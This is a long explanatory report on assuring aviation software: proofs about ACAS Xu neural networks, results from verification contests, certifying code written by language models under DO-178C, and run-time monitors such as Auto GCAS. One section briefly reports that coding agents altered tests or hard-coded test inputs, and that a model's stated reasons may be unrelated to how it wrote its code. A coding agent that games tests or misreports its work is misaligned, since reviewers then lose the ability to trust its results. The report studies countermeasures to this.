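Katz and colleagues' solver, Reluplex, also puts off splitting. It looks for an input that breaks the property, temporarily allowing a unit's output not to match its input. It repairs these mismatches one at a time, and splits a unit into two cases only after repairing it five times. The researchers often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the units settled all the others. On eight simple test questions with a four-hour limit, the best general-purpose solver solved three, while Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

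The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. Reluplex ran out of time on some of the ten properties in the main experiment:

| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distant and much slower intruder | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed value | Proved for 41 networks; out of time on 4 |
| The same | "Clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network; refuted for 35 |
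| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | The advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Slower intruder straight ahead, flying away | The advice is not "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested |
| Large vertical separation | The advice is never a strong turn | Out of time on the 1 network tested |
| Large vertical separation, previous advice "weak left" | The advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | Refuted for the 1 network tested |
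| Four other situations | The network gives one particular piece of advice | Proved, for 1 network each |

The 35 refutations in the second row exposed a poor requirement. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, and the researchers later decided that this was acceptable even when the intruder was far away. The refutation in the sixth row exposed a fault in the network, whose advice differed from the table it was supposed to imitate. Simulations had already shown this difference, and the researchers planned to remove it by retraining.

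Retraining is a much less precise repair than correcting a line of code. It can change every weight, so none of the proofs about the old network apply to the new one. Engineers must rerun them all, and those in the first row alone took more than four days of computing.

These properties are also weak specifications. A network that always advised "strong right" would satisfy the third and fourth, although it would make the drone fly in circles.

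### Proving that two aircraft never collide

Proving the property about an approaching intruder rules out one absurd piece of advice, but it doesn't guarantee that the aircraft will avoid a head-on collision. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they cover 1,800 feet in less than a second. Even if the drone immediately turned at 3 degrees per second, it would move only about 22 feet sideways in that time. Whether the aircraft collide therefore depends mostly on what the network advised earlier.

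To prove that the drone and the intruder never collide, engineers have to model a loop in which a network gives advice, the drone turns, both aircraft move, and the sensors supply new inputs, possibly to a different one of the 45 networks. They also have to assume limits on what the intruder does, because no advice can save the drone from a faster aircraft that chases it. Other researchers had already looked for regions in which the advice in a related system's table can't lead to a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining that method with their own but left the collision proof to future work.

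Proofs about such loops are possible for small systems. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe one approach in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, their report on an annual contest between solvers. Researchers train an extra network, called a safety certificate, to mark which states are safe. The solver then checks that every marked state meets the safety limits and that no step leads from a marked state to an unmarked one. Model checkers use the same induction. The contest's examples have two to six state variables and networks of 1,000 to 4,000 trained numbers.

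### Solvers in 2025 and 2026

The contest also shows how much solvers have improved since Reluplex. Checking an ACAS Xu property originally took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2025 the organisers allowed 116 seconds for each check. The winning solver, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 questions in the main part of the contest, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples.

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list networks of very different sizes:

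| Task | Trained numbers | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 |
| Steering a taxiing aircraft | 203,000 | 4 |
| Recognising objects from a moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 150,000 |

The solvers tried to verify these networks, but a proof about a large network can still be narrow. For example, some of the questions about VGGNet16 involve changing only one pixel.

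Vibecheck, the solver that came second in 2026, was mostly written by an AI system. Its developers made it with Claude Code in two months. People can check a solver's counterexample by running the network on it, but when a solver claims that no counterexample exists, the contest doesn't require a proof that a separate program can check. Kaulen and colleagues call such proofs a longer-term goal. Until solvers provide them, engineers have to include the solvers in the trusted base, so an AI-written solver needs much more scrutiny than an AI-written proof in Lean or Rocq. The organisers guard against false claims by deducting 150 points for a wrong answer and giving 10 for a right one. They also include questions with hidden counterexamples, so any solver that claims a proof for one of these must have a bug.

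### Rounding

Many solvers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round. With three-digit arithmetic, for example, 1.00 + 0.004 gives 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.01. A network adds many numbers, and different processors may add them in different orders. When two pieces of advice have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the network recommends.

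Rounding affects the solver too. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact arithmetic was too slow. It regularly measured the accumulated error and went back to the original equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this "does not guarantee soundness". In 2025, the contest's organisers found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but not on another. They now check counterexamples with fixed software, but Ladner and colleagues point out that this software also rounds, so borderline cases remain.

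Engineers can deal with this by proving a slightly stronger property. If they prove that the winning score is always better than every other score by at least 0.01, and that rounding on the aircraft's processor changes each score by less than 0.005, rounding can't change the advice. The second proof has to be about that processor, because a graphics card in a laboratory may round differently.

### A camera that must recognise a runway

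ACAS Xu is unusually easy to specify because each of its inputs is a measured quantity. Suppose that another network examines pictures from a camera in the aircraft's nose and reports whether there is a runway ahead. The property might be:

> If a runway is in view, the output is "runway".

To verify that a neural network recognises runways, a solver needs a condition that defines which inputs show a runway. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels is a list of 1.8 million numbers, and nobody can write that condition for such a list. It would have to include runways at dusk, in rain and half hidden by cloud, but exclude motorways. An exact condition would itself amount to a program that recognises runways, so the network would be unnecessary.

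Engineers therefore use several partial substitutes. They start by narrowing the task, for example to daylight approaches to a list of paved runways with at least five kilometres of visibility. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, they also have to find out where a model's confidence falls and show that its limits don't create unacceptable risks. The aircraft must also detect when it is outside the permitted conditions. It can calculate its approach angle from other instruments, but recognising a patch of fog over the runway is another perception problem.

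The training and test pictures then have to cover those conditions. Four times of day, five kinds of weather, six distances and 50 runways give 6,000 combinations, and each needs many pictures with correct labels. The data serves as part of the specification, so a wrong label can do the same damage as a wrong requirement. But the data only gives examples, and doesn't define what the network should do with any other picture.

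To prove that a network is robust, engineers take a correctly labelled picture and prove that the network gives the same answer for every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. This covers an enormous number of pictures, but they all look nearly the same to a person. One set of networks in the contest has to recognise objects when the camera moves, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. An aircraft landing at 70 metres per second travels that far in about a seventh of a microsecond. Robustness also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Two image classifiers in the 2025 contest, trained to be robust, were right about only 60 per cent of ordinary test pictures.

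Another approach is to replace the camera with a model that generates images. In the taxiing example, a second network generates the view from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The solver analyses both networks together, so it has four inputs to cover instead of thousands of pixels. Engineers can then state a property in terms of the aircraft's real position. The proof covers every image the model can generate, but engineers have to assume that the real camera never shows anything else, and two numbers are unlikely to represent snow, glare and a parked lorry.

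### Arguments about unseen inputs

These substitutes don't show how the network behaves on pictures unlike the examples. A network generalises if it also works on inputs that weren't in its training data. MathWorks' *Top 10 Countdown* includes a session in which Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace presents a way to verify generalisation with formal methods for avionics.

The number of inputs largely determines what such methods can achieve. One approach divides all possible inputs into small boxes and proves a property for each box. Dividing each of an ACAS Xu network's five inputs into 20 intervals gives 3.2 million boxes, which is a lot of work but possible. For the runway camera, even with two intervals per input, the number of boxes would be 2 to the power of 1.8 million, which has more than 540,000 digits.

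For cameras, engineers therefore have to rely partly on statistics. If the network makes no mistakes on 3,000 pictures drawn at random from the conditions it will meet, they can be 95 per cent confident that it is wrong less than once in 1,000 pictures. This is much weaker than a guarantee of at most one failure in a billion flight hours. The calculation also assumes that the pictures are independent, but a camera takes many almost identical pictures during one approach.

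Some learned components fall between these extremes. Collins Aerospace supplied the contest with networks that estimate the remaining life of a part, such as a bearing or a hydraulic pump, from sensor readings over time. Kaulen and colleagues list three kinds of property for them. Two apply only near chosen examples. Small changes in the readings should have little effect on the estimate, and a steady shift in the readings should move it in one direction. The third requires the estimate to stay within set limits for all readings in a given range. Engineers can write such requirements because they know what the readings mean, but a network could meet them all and still give poor estimates.

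### Rules for learned components in late 2026

Neither EASA nor the FAA appears to have finished its rules for learned components. According to Ryan, EASA published its first proposal in November 2025. It contains general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September EASA had still not issued its responses. A second proposal will adapt the standards to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also extended its separate concept paper to cover reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and advanced automation in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent.

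EASA can also assess individual products before the general rules are ready. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* mentions an AI system for detecting other aircraft. The head of EASA's AI programme said the agency might certify it early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once it was in service.

The FAA is developing guidance too. Military & Aerospace Electronics reported in July 2026 that both agencies were adapting existing safety principles to learned software rather than replacing them. Their work covers data quality, model validation, human oversight and monitoring after the system enters service. Unsettled questions include retraining.

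Manufacturers are also waiting for a joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation and formed a joint committee in 2019. The committee's first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out what a standard for machine learning would need, followed by a list of agreed terms in 2024. The standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, covers the development and certification of aircraft and ground equipment that use machine learning.

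The committee opened a draft to public comment on 1 August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). That month, slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target for publication. But EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published that June, still listed the standard as under development, and the standard appears not to have been published since. EUROCAE aims to publish the supporting information and a separate report on reinforcement learning in June 2027.

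According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, manufacturers will probably begin with narrow applications that engineers can verify thoroughly. A network like those for ACAS Xu, with five measured inputs and five possible outputs, fits that description much better than a runway camera. If manufacturers install the camera, engineers can still prove properties of the conventional software that receives its output, including a monitor that compares the reported runway with the aircraft's position.

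## Certification rules applied to machine-written code

The rules for learned components are unfinished, but DO-178C already applies to code written by a language model because it is ordinary source code. None of the standard's objectives specifies who or what must write the code, but several work well only if the author can explain it and a second person is likely to notice the author's mistakes.

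### How DO-178C assures conventional software

The software's level determines how many objectives a manufacturer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking, a requirement the standard calls independence.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every statement and branch, and the separate effect of each condition |
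| B | 69 | 18 | Every statement and branch |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No rule |

EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) calls the standard an acceptable means of compliance but not the only one. A manufacturer may use another means if it gives equivalent safety and EASA approves it.

Engineers turn the system requirements into high-level requirements for the software, then into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. For the elevator limiter that depends on airspeed, the low-level requirements might be:

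- For an airspeed v from 0 to 150 knots, the limit L is 25 degrees. From 150 to 350 knots, it is 25 × (150 / v)².
- The function returns u if u is between -L and L, and otherwise the nearer limit.

Engineers record which high-level requirement each low-level requirement comes from and which code implements it. They must also be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Reviewers compare each stage with the one above it.

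Testers then work out the expected results from the requirements, without looking at the code:

| Command u | Airspeed v | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 120 | 10 |
| 30 | 120 | 25 |
| -30 | 120 | -25 |
| 20 | 300 | 6.25 |

Engineers also add tests with abnormal inputs, such as a negative airspeed. A tool records which parts of the code the tests have run, a measure called structural coverage. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may serve no requirement. DO-178C calls code that serves no requirement extraneous code, and manufacturers have to show that there is none.

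Level A has a stricter rule for decisions that combine several conditions. The A320's reversers, for example, deployed only if the left and right shock absorbers were both compressed. Testers need three cases (both compressed, only the left, and only the right) to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. The software involved in the Warsaw accident met its requirements, so it would have passed all three tests.

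### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

Under DO-333, a proof can replace both the normal and the abnormal tests of low-level requirements, as it does in Airbus's unit proof. Structural coverage makes no sense for a proof because nothing runs. Moy and Ledinot describe the four activities that replace it:

| Activity | What engineers must show | Example from the limiter |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | Every requirement has a proof and every assumption has a justification | Someone justifies the assumption that v is never above 350 |
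| Complete | The requirements give an output for every input condition, and an input condition for every output | The requirements say nothing about v = 450 |
| Data flow | Each output depends only on the inputs it should | The result depends on u and v and nothing else |
| Extraneous code | Nothing in the program lacks a requirement | A person looks for code that can't run |

A tool can check that the cases in a contract leave no gaps, but Moy and Ledinot point out that it can't detect every missing requirement, such as a limit on how fast the elevator moves.

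Engineers usually prove properties of source code, so they also have to show that the binary preserves those properties. They still need tests on the target computer to check how the software works with the hardware. Suppose the air-data unit sends the airspeed in kilometres per hour instead of knots. At 300 knots, the limiter receives 556 and allows only 1.8 degrees of elevator. The limiter meets its contract for the number it received, so the fault appears only when engineers connect the two units.

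### A level A function from a language model

Suppose an engineer gives a language model the two low-level requirements and receives this:

```
limit(u, v):
    if v > 400 then return 0
    L = 25
    if v > 150 then L = 25 * (150 / v)^2
    if u > L then return L
    if u < -L then return -L
    return u
```

The first line does not implement any requirement, and it would leave a pilot with a faulty airspeed sensor and no working elevator. It might look sensible because the aircraft flies at no more than 350 knots, so a reading of 400 means the sensor is wrong.

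The four tests in the table pass. The coverage tool then reports that "return 0" never ran, and the engineers find no requirement for it. They have to delete the line or write a requirement and justify it.

A proof might miss the line "return 0". If the contract assumes that v is at most 350, the line can never run under that assumption, so the proof succeeds. The completeness check should catch the problem, because the requirements specify no output for v = 450. If the engineers extend the formula to all higher speeds, the proof fails because the function returns 0 instead of 2.8 for u = 10 and v = 450.

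The main objectives then fare as follows:

| Objective | With a language model as author | What a proof can supply |
|---|---|---|
| The requirements are accurate and consistent | Works unchanged if people wrote them | Exposes contradictions and some gaps, but not a wrong limit |
| Code and requirements trace to each other | The model can suggest the links, but someone has to check them | Exposes behaviour that the contract forbids |
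| The code follows a coding standard | Works unchanged, because a tool does most of the checking | Nothing |
| The code meets its low-level requirements | Tests still work, but they sample only some inputs | Covers every input |
| The software works on the target computer | Works unchanged | Some limits on timing and memory; tests remain |
| Design decisions have recorded reasons | Doubtful | Nothing |
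| Someone other than the author verifies the code | Doubtful if the same model does both | A mechanical check that doesn't depend on the author |
| Engineers can reproduce the software and its evidence | Works for saved code, but not for a model's opinion of the code | Anyone can check the proof again |

The first row is also doubtful if a model writes the requirements. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026) describes a framework in which language models draft both high-level and low-level requirements. If a model drafted the limiter's requirements and included the line about 400 knots, the code, tests and proof would all match that line.

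### Compliance with MISRA

DO-178C requires manufacturers to define a coding standard. A common choice is MISRA C++, a set of rules against ambiguous or error-prone code. Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, asked five free chatbots for checksum programs that were "100% compliant" with it. (A checksum is a number that reveals whether data has changed in transit.) A static analysis tool checked the results against the 2008 edition:

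| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13, and the program didn't compile |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 |

These totals make the code look worse than it was. Twelve of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from one line of test data, where the tool flagged how eight numbers were converted to bytes. The checksum calculations themselves contained only one violation of a mandatory rule, which ChatGPT corrected when Umer pointed it out.

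The study used a single prompt for each chatbot, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Even for those models, an automated tool could find violations easily, and an agent can keep revising its code until the tool reports none. Coding standards are therefore unlikely to keep machine-written code out of aircraft. Meeting them also doesn't show that code is correct, since a limiter with 52 in place of 25 could satisfy every MISRA rule.

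### Reasons, independence, reading and repeatability

DO-178C expects engineers to record why they added any requirement that doesn't follow from a higher one, so that safety analysts can assess it. The line about 400 knots is in effect such a requirement. A reviewer can ask a human author why it is there and learn, for example, that an older aircraft needed it. A language model will also give a reason, but it composes that reason when asked, and the reason may be unrelated to how it produced the line. Engineers can treat every unexplained decision as an error until one of them can justify it.

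Independence between writing the code and checking it is harder to preserve. Suppose the requirement is written in words, and the model's code makes the limit inversely proportional to the airspeed instead of to its square. At 300 knots, the code allows 12.5 degrees, which puts twice the design force on the tail. If the same model also writes the tests, they may use 12.5 degrees as the correct result, and its review may confirm that the code and tests agree.

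A test can take its expected result from the code it is supposed to check. *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (Seres, 2025) gives an example of a generated test that calls the function twice and checks that the results match. Seres works for Astra Labs, which sells AI software for process assurance, but the problem is easy to confirm by reading the test.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, tested how much it helps to separate testing from coding. They inserted 46 faults into three small services built by coding agents. A model that had not seen the original agent's conversation wrote tests that found more of these faults than the original agent's tests did. It also exposed ambiguities in the specification, though its tests occasionally specified the wrong expected result. Using a model from another company didn't increase the number of faults found.

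This suggests that engineers should at least keep the author's code and reasoning away from whoever writes the tests. The experiment doesn't settle whether one company's model can check its own work. It measured whether tests caught faults inserted into correct programs, so it couldn't show whether the author and tester would misread a requirement in the same way.

Sion and April also hide the tests from the coding agent. When a test fails, the agent receives only the failing case, such as "at u = 20 and v = 300, the function returned 12.5", so it can't tailor its code to the rest of the tests. They cite studies in which coding agents altered tests or wrote the test inputs into their programs.

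The amount people have to read is another difficulty. Moy and Ledinot report that projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on all other development. On such a project, verification takes seven-eighths of the budget, so even if writing the code cost nothing, the project would save less than one-eighth of its budget. If a model produces code faster than people can verify it, the extra code waits. Sion and April propose that, instead of inspecting the code, people inspect and approve a contract stating what evidence each requirement needs. The contract grows with the number of requirements rather than the number of lines of code. But DO-178C currently includes reviews of the source code, so a manufacturer would need a proof or an approved alternative to replace them.

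A language model may give different code for the same prompt, but engineers save the source code and never need to generate it again. The inconsistency matters more when the code has to change, because EASA expects manufacturers to analyse the effect of each modification and repeat any verification it requires. If an engineer asks a newer model to remove one line and it rewrites the whole function, most of the earlier evidence no longer applies. A model's review of code is also weak evidence if asking the same question again might produce a different answer.

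### Qualifying the tool

Manufacturers can avoid checking a tool's output if they qualify the tool. According to LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a document from a tool vendor, the aim is confidence at least equal to that of the work the tool replaces. The effort depends on the software's level and on which of three criteria describes the tool's use. The tool qualification level (TQL) runs from 1, the most demanding, to 5. Rapita Systems publishes a version of this table:

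| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so it could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| 2. The tool could miss an error, and engineers also use its result to drop other work | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could only miss an error in the check it automates | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

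A conventional code generator, which translates graphical models into C, falls under criterion 1. It turns each symbol in the model into code by a fixed rule, so its maker can write down all the rules, test them and show that the generator follows them. Engineers who use the qualified generator can then check the model and skip many checks of the generated code. Qualifying the generator is expensive for the maker but worthwhile, because many projects can use it.

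A language model that writes level A code would also fall under criterion 1 and need TQL-1, which is about as demanding as level A itself. Its maker would have to specify what code it should produce for each prompt, but nobody can list the prompts or trace billions of weights to requirements. The maker may also replace the model within months. Seres describes qualification as "currently not feasible for LLMs".

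Engineers don't have to qualify a tool if they verify its output by other means. *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, an information paper from an industry user group, states this for tools that could insert errors, but the paper is not official guidance. Manufacturers already treat most compilers this way. So an engineer can use any language model to write the limiter if the later checks would be enough for code from an unknown source.

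If people do all of those checks, they lose much of the time the model saved. The practical alternative is to qualify the proof tool. The tool can't insert an error into the limiter, so it needs only TQL-4 or TQL-5, even at level A. Its main requirement, that it must never accept a program that breaks its contract, is also easy to state.

Qualification still takes work. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of the model checker of the same name, lists a document describing what the tool should do and what it doesn't cover, a verification plan, a process for reporting faults, and controls to ensure that developers use the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need qualifying again. Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in the summer of 2026, and a manufacturer that relied on Lean would have had to assess each one. Programs other than the small kernel also need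 qualifying. If engineers write the limiter in C, for example, another tool has to translate the code and contract into logic, and a mistake in that translation could make a faulty limiter look correct.

Vendors have begun to sell products that pair AI-written code with formal proofs. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026, advertises one called GNAT Foundry, whose proofs are in SPARK, a language designed for verification. AdaCore says the product "proves every line". That claim doesn't show how strong the proofs are, since even a basic proof that code has no run-time errors covers every line.

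### What the authorities have said

EASA (2026) has made the clearest statement so far, in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities. It wrote that AI tools "whose outputs are fully and independently verified may not require qualification", and that a tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk if people rely on its output in safety-related work without verifying it. This extends the existing principle to AI, but the paper doesn't mention code generation or explain whether verification by a second language model would count as independent.

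The rules for AI tools may become more detailed. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of work for 2024 to 2027, alongside the rules for AI on aircraft. ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of slides from a project on Linux in safety-critical systems, mentions a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. The standard isn't specific to aviation.

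The FAA's AI roadmap covers AI in aircraft and their operation rather than in software development, but one of its principles is still relevant: "Treat AI as a tool, not a human." If authorities applied this to programming, the engineer who prompted the model would count as the limiter's author and couldn't also be its independent reviewer. Asking the model to review the code in a second conversation would be another use of a tool, and its approval would count only if engineers qualified the tool or checked the result. DO-178C does allow a tool to provide independence. LDRA's *Aviation Software* claims that qualified tools can remove the need for separate staff, though LDRA sells such tools and has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

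### Whether the author matters

One position is that certification depends on the evidence about the code, not on who wrote it. DO-178C has always had to account for authors' mistakes, because people make them too, and EASA's statement on tools follows the same reasoning. In 2021, a joint EASA and FAA task force produced twenty criteria for accepting alternatives to DO-178C, each stating an intent rather than a fixed procedure. On this view, two limiters that pass every review, test and coverage check are equally good, even if a machine wrote one of them.

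The opposing position is that the evidence was sufficient only for code written by people, because the process's good record comes from such code. Suppose reviews and tests catch 99 in every 100 errors. One error would remain in a program where engineers had made 100, and ten in a program where a model had made 1,000. The checks may also catch a smaller share of a model's errors, because reviewers have learned to look for the mistakes people make. *Culture Clashes* (2026), a paper on language models in safety-critical engineering, warns that the models' output is still prone to errors and may not meet the necessary standard.

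The second position is right about evidence that samples a program's behaviour. Four tests of the limiter support a conclusion about all other inputs only if the limiter's author was unlikely to write code that works for those four inputs and fails on others. The first position is right about proofs of full functional correctness, which rule out such code regardless of who or what wrote it. Manufacturers that use language models for level A code therefore have a stronger reason to replace low-level tests with proofs than they had when people wrote the code.

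## Monitors, backup controllers and dissimilar computers

Engineers can't prove that a network recognises every runway, but they can still let it control the aircraft if a simpler system can take over in time. In this approach, called run-time assurance, a complex, unproved controller flies the aircraft while a small, verified monitor keeps checking whether the aircraft could still recover from its present state. A verified backup controller takes over before recovery becomes impossible.

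### Simplex and the ASTM F3269 standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Seto and others proposed in 1998. In 2001, Sha applied it to aerospace and described it as using "simplicity to control complexity". According to *Certified Control* (2021), the Boeing 777 similarly runs its complex main controller alongside a secondary one that uses control laws from the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of the simpler design.

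The standards organisation ASTM published a standard for run-time assurance, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan and colleagues describe four parts that surround the complex controller:

| Part | What it does | Example for avoiding the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use it | Compares two altimeters |
| Safety monitor | Detects that the aircraft is close to a limit | Compares the height with the height needed to pull up |
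| Switch | Connects one of the controllers to the aircraft | Disconnects the learned controller |
| Recovery function | Returns the aircraft to a safe state | Levels the wings and pulls up |

Manufacturers must develop these parts to the level that the complex controller would otherwise have needed. If a failure of that controller could be catastrophic, these parts all need level A but the controller doesn't, which is the main attraction of the design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) says that manufacturers can use functions that lack the usual DO-178 evidence, including car components and programs whose source code is unavailable. They can also upgrade the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. This would suit neural networks, because retraining a network doesn't affect a proof about the monitor. ASTM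 wrote the standard for unmanned aircraft but says parts of it may also apply to crewed ones.

The guarantee holds only where the monitor and backup work. For every condition in which the complex controller may fly, engineers need a monitor that can detect the danger and a backup that can deal with it. If either is missing, they must add it or forbid flight in that condition. For example, an aircraft needs about twice its normal lift to pull up at 10 m/s², and its wings can't produce that much below about 1.4 times its stalling speed. A backup that relies on pulling up this hard therefore can't protect an aircraft flying more slowly than that.

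### When the monitor has to act

Suppose an aircraft is descending at v metres per second. Detecting the danger and switching controllers takes t seconds, and the backup can then slow the descent at a metres per second squared. The aircraft needs this much height:

> h = v × t + v² / (2 × a)

An aircraft descending at 50 metres per second drops 25 metres if the backup needs 0.5 seconds to take over. It drops another 125 metres if the backup then slows the descent by 10 metres per second every second, so the monitor must act at least 150 metres above the ground. Engineers do not need to know how the learned controller works to prove that a monitor following this rule keeps the aircraft from hitting the ground.

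They do have to consider what that controller might do during the half-second delay. The formula assumes that the descent stays at 50 m/s, but a faulty controller could be pushing the nose down. If it increases the descent by 10 m/s every second, the aircraft is descending at 55 m/s when the backup takes over and needs 177.5 metres in total. Other assumptions matter about as much:

| Assumption | Height at which the monitor must act |
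|---|---|
| The original figures | 150 m |
| The learned controller steepens the descent during the delay | 177.5 m |
| Detection and switching take 1 second | 175 m |
| The backup can manage only 8 m/s² | 181 m |
| The altimeter may read 20 m too high, and the map may show the ground 30 m too low | 200 m |
| All of these changes together | 330 m |

Measurement errors can break the guarantee even if the monitor's program is correct. Suppose the monitor uses the original figure of 150 metres but the altimeter reads 20 metres too high. The monitor acts at a true height of 130 metres, and the backup has 105 metres left to stop the descent. It needs 125, so the aircraft hits the ground at 20 m/s. The same happens if a hill is 20 metres higher than the terrain map shows. As with the limiter's airspeed, engineers can allow for such errors only if they know how large the errors might be.

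A large margin makes the aircraft less useful. An airliner about to land descends at roughly 3.5 m/s, for which the formula requires only 2.4 metres of height. With the 50-metre margin for altimeter and map errors, the monitor would abort every landing at about 52 metres. Engineers could relax the limit near a runway, but the monitor would then need the runway's location. If that came from the learned runway camera, the monitor would be relying on the component it is supposed to guard against. F3269 therefore requires the input manager to check such data first, for example against the aircraft's position.

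A cautious monitor can also switch back and forth between controllers when the aircraft is near a limit, so engineers must decide when to return control to the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions a variant, Neural Simplex, that reduces unnecessary takeovers by passing some information from the safe controller to the complex one.

The backup itself may be hard to verify. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an approach that does not assume the backup is safe. Before accepting a command from the complex controller, the monitor can simulate what the backup would do next. If the simulated path is safe, the monitor saves it and accepts the command. If not, the aircraft follows the last saved path.

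*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) proves that a design of this type is safe. In one simulated case study, the design prevented collisions among groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. Whether this result applies to real aircraft depends on how closely the simulation matches them.

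### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The best flight record for this kind of protection comes from fighters with human pilots. A pilot who is distracted or loses consciousness in a hard turn can fly a working aircraft into the ground. DefenceTalk cites 34 such accidents among US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) works much like the monitor above. According to AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, it uses GPS and a digital terrain database to check the ground around the aircraft's current and predicted path. If a collision is imminent, it starts a recovery at the last instant. According to Asia Times, it returns control to the pilot at a safe height. The pilot can also override it.

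Acting late means the system interrupts pilots less. Fighter pilots often fly fast and low on purpose, so a system with the 330-metre limit in the table would interrupt many safe manoeuvres, and pilots might override it. But acting late also leaves little margin for errors in the aircraft's position data or the map.

Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the US Air Force's fighters, says the test programme ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were typical, testers could be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than once in about 560 attempts. That level of assurance would be far too low for an airliner's main flight controls, but it is very useful in a system that acts only when a crash is seconds away.

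By 2016 more than 600 F-16s had the software, and it had saved four pilots. In one case, the system began to pull the aircraft up at 8,760 feet and 652 knots while an instructor was telling the student to do so, according to Fighter Sweep. Lockheed Martin, the F-16's maker, later counted 10 pilots and 9 aircraft saved, according to Defence Blog. That count is several years old, and the system was still in service in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

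This record shows that a monitor and backup can act late enough for pilots to tolerate them and still save aircraft. It is weaker evidence that they can guard against a learned controller's failures, because pilots rarely get into a dive they can't recover from. A faulty network might do so often, or might enter a spin that the backup can't recover from.

There is much less flight evidence with learned controllers. In 2023, learned controllers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. Safety pilots on board could take over but reportedly didn't need to during the dogfights. F3269 allows a person to act as the recovery function, but people react more slowly than software. If a pilot needs two seconds to notice the danger and take over, the aircraft in the example needs 225 metres instead of 150.

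The other public examples are mostly designs. F3269 has appendices on a machine-learning autopilot and on an unmanned aircraft with neural-network flight control. *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a Collins Aerospace slide deck, places a learned component inside the F3269 architecture and proposes to verify the architecture with formal methods.

### Two programs for the same task

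A monitor is most useful when checking an answer is easier than producing it. When checking is no easier, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest independently developing a second version of the component and comparing the two versions' results. The Airbus A310 did this for its slats and flaps, the panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing. Two different programs ran on different processors, and if their outputs disagreed by too much for too long, the system disconnected. This was safe because the crew could still land.

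With three or more programs, the computer can take the majority answer, a method called N-version programming. It works very well if the programs fail independently. But if they make the same mistake on the same input, the computer accepts the wrong answer without raising an alarm.

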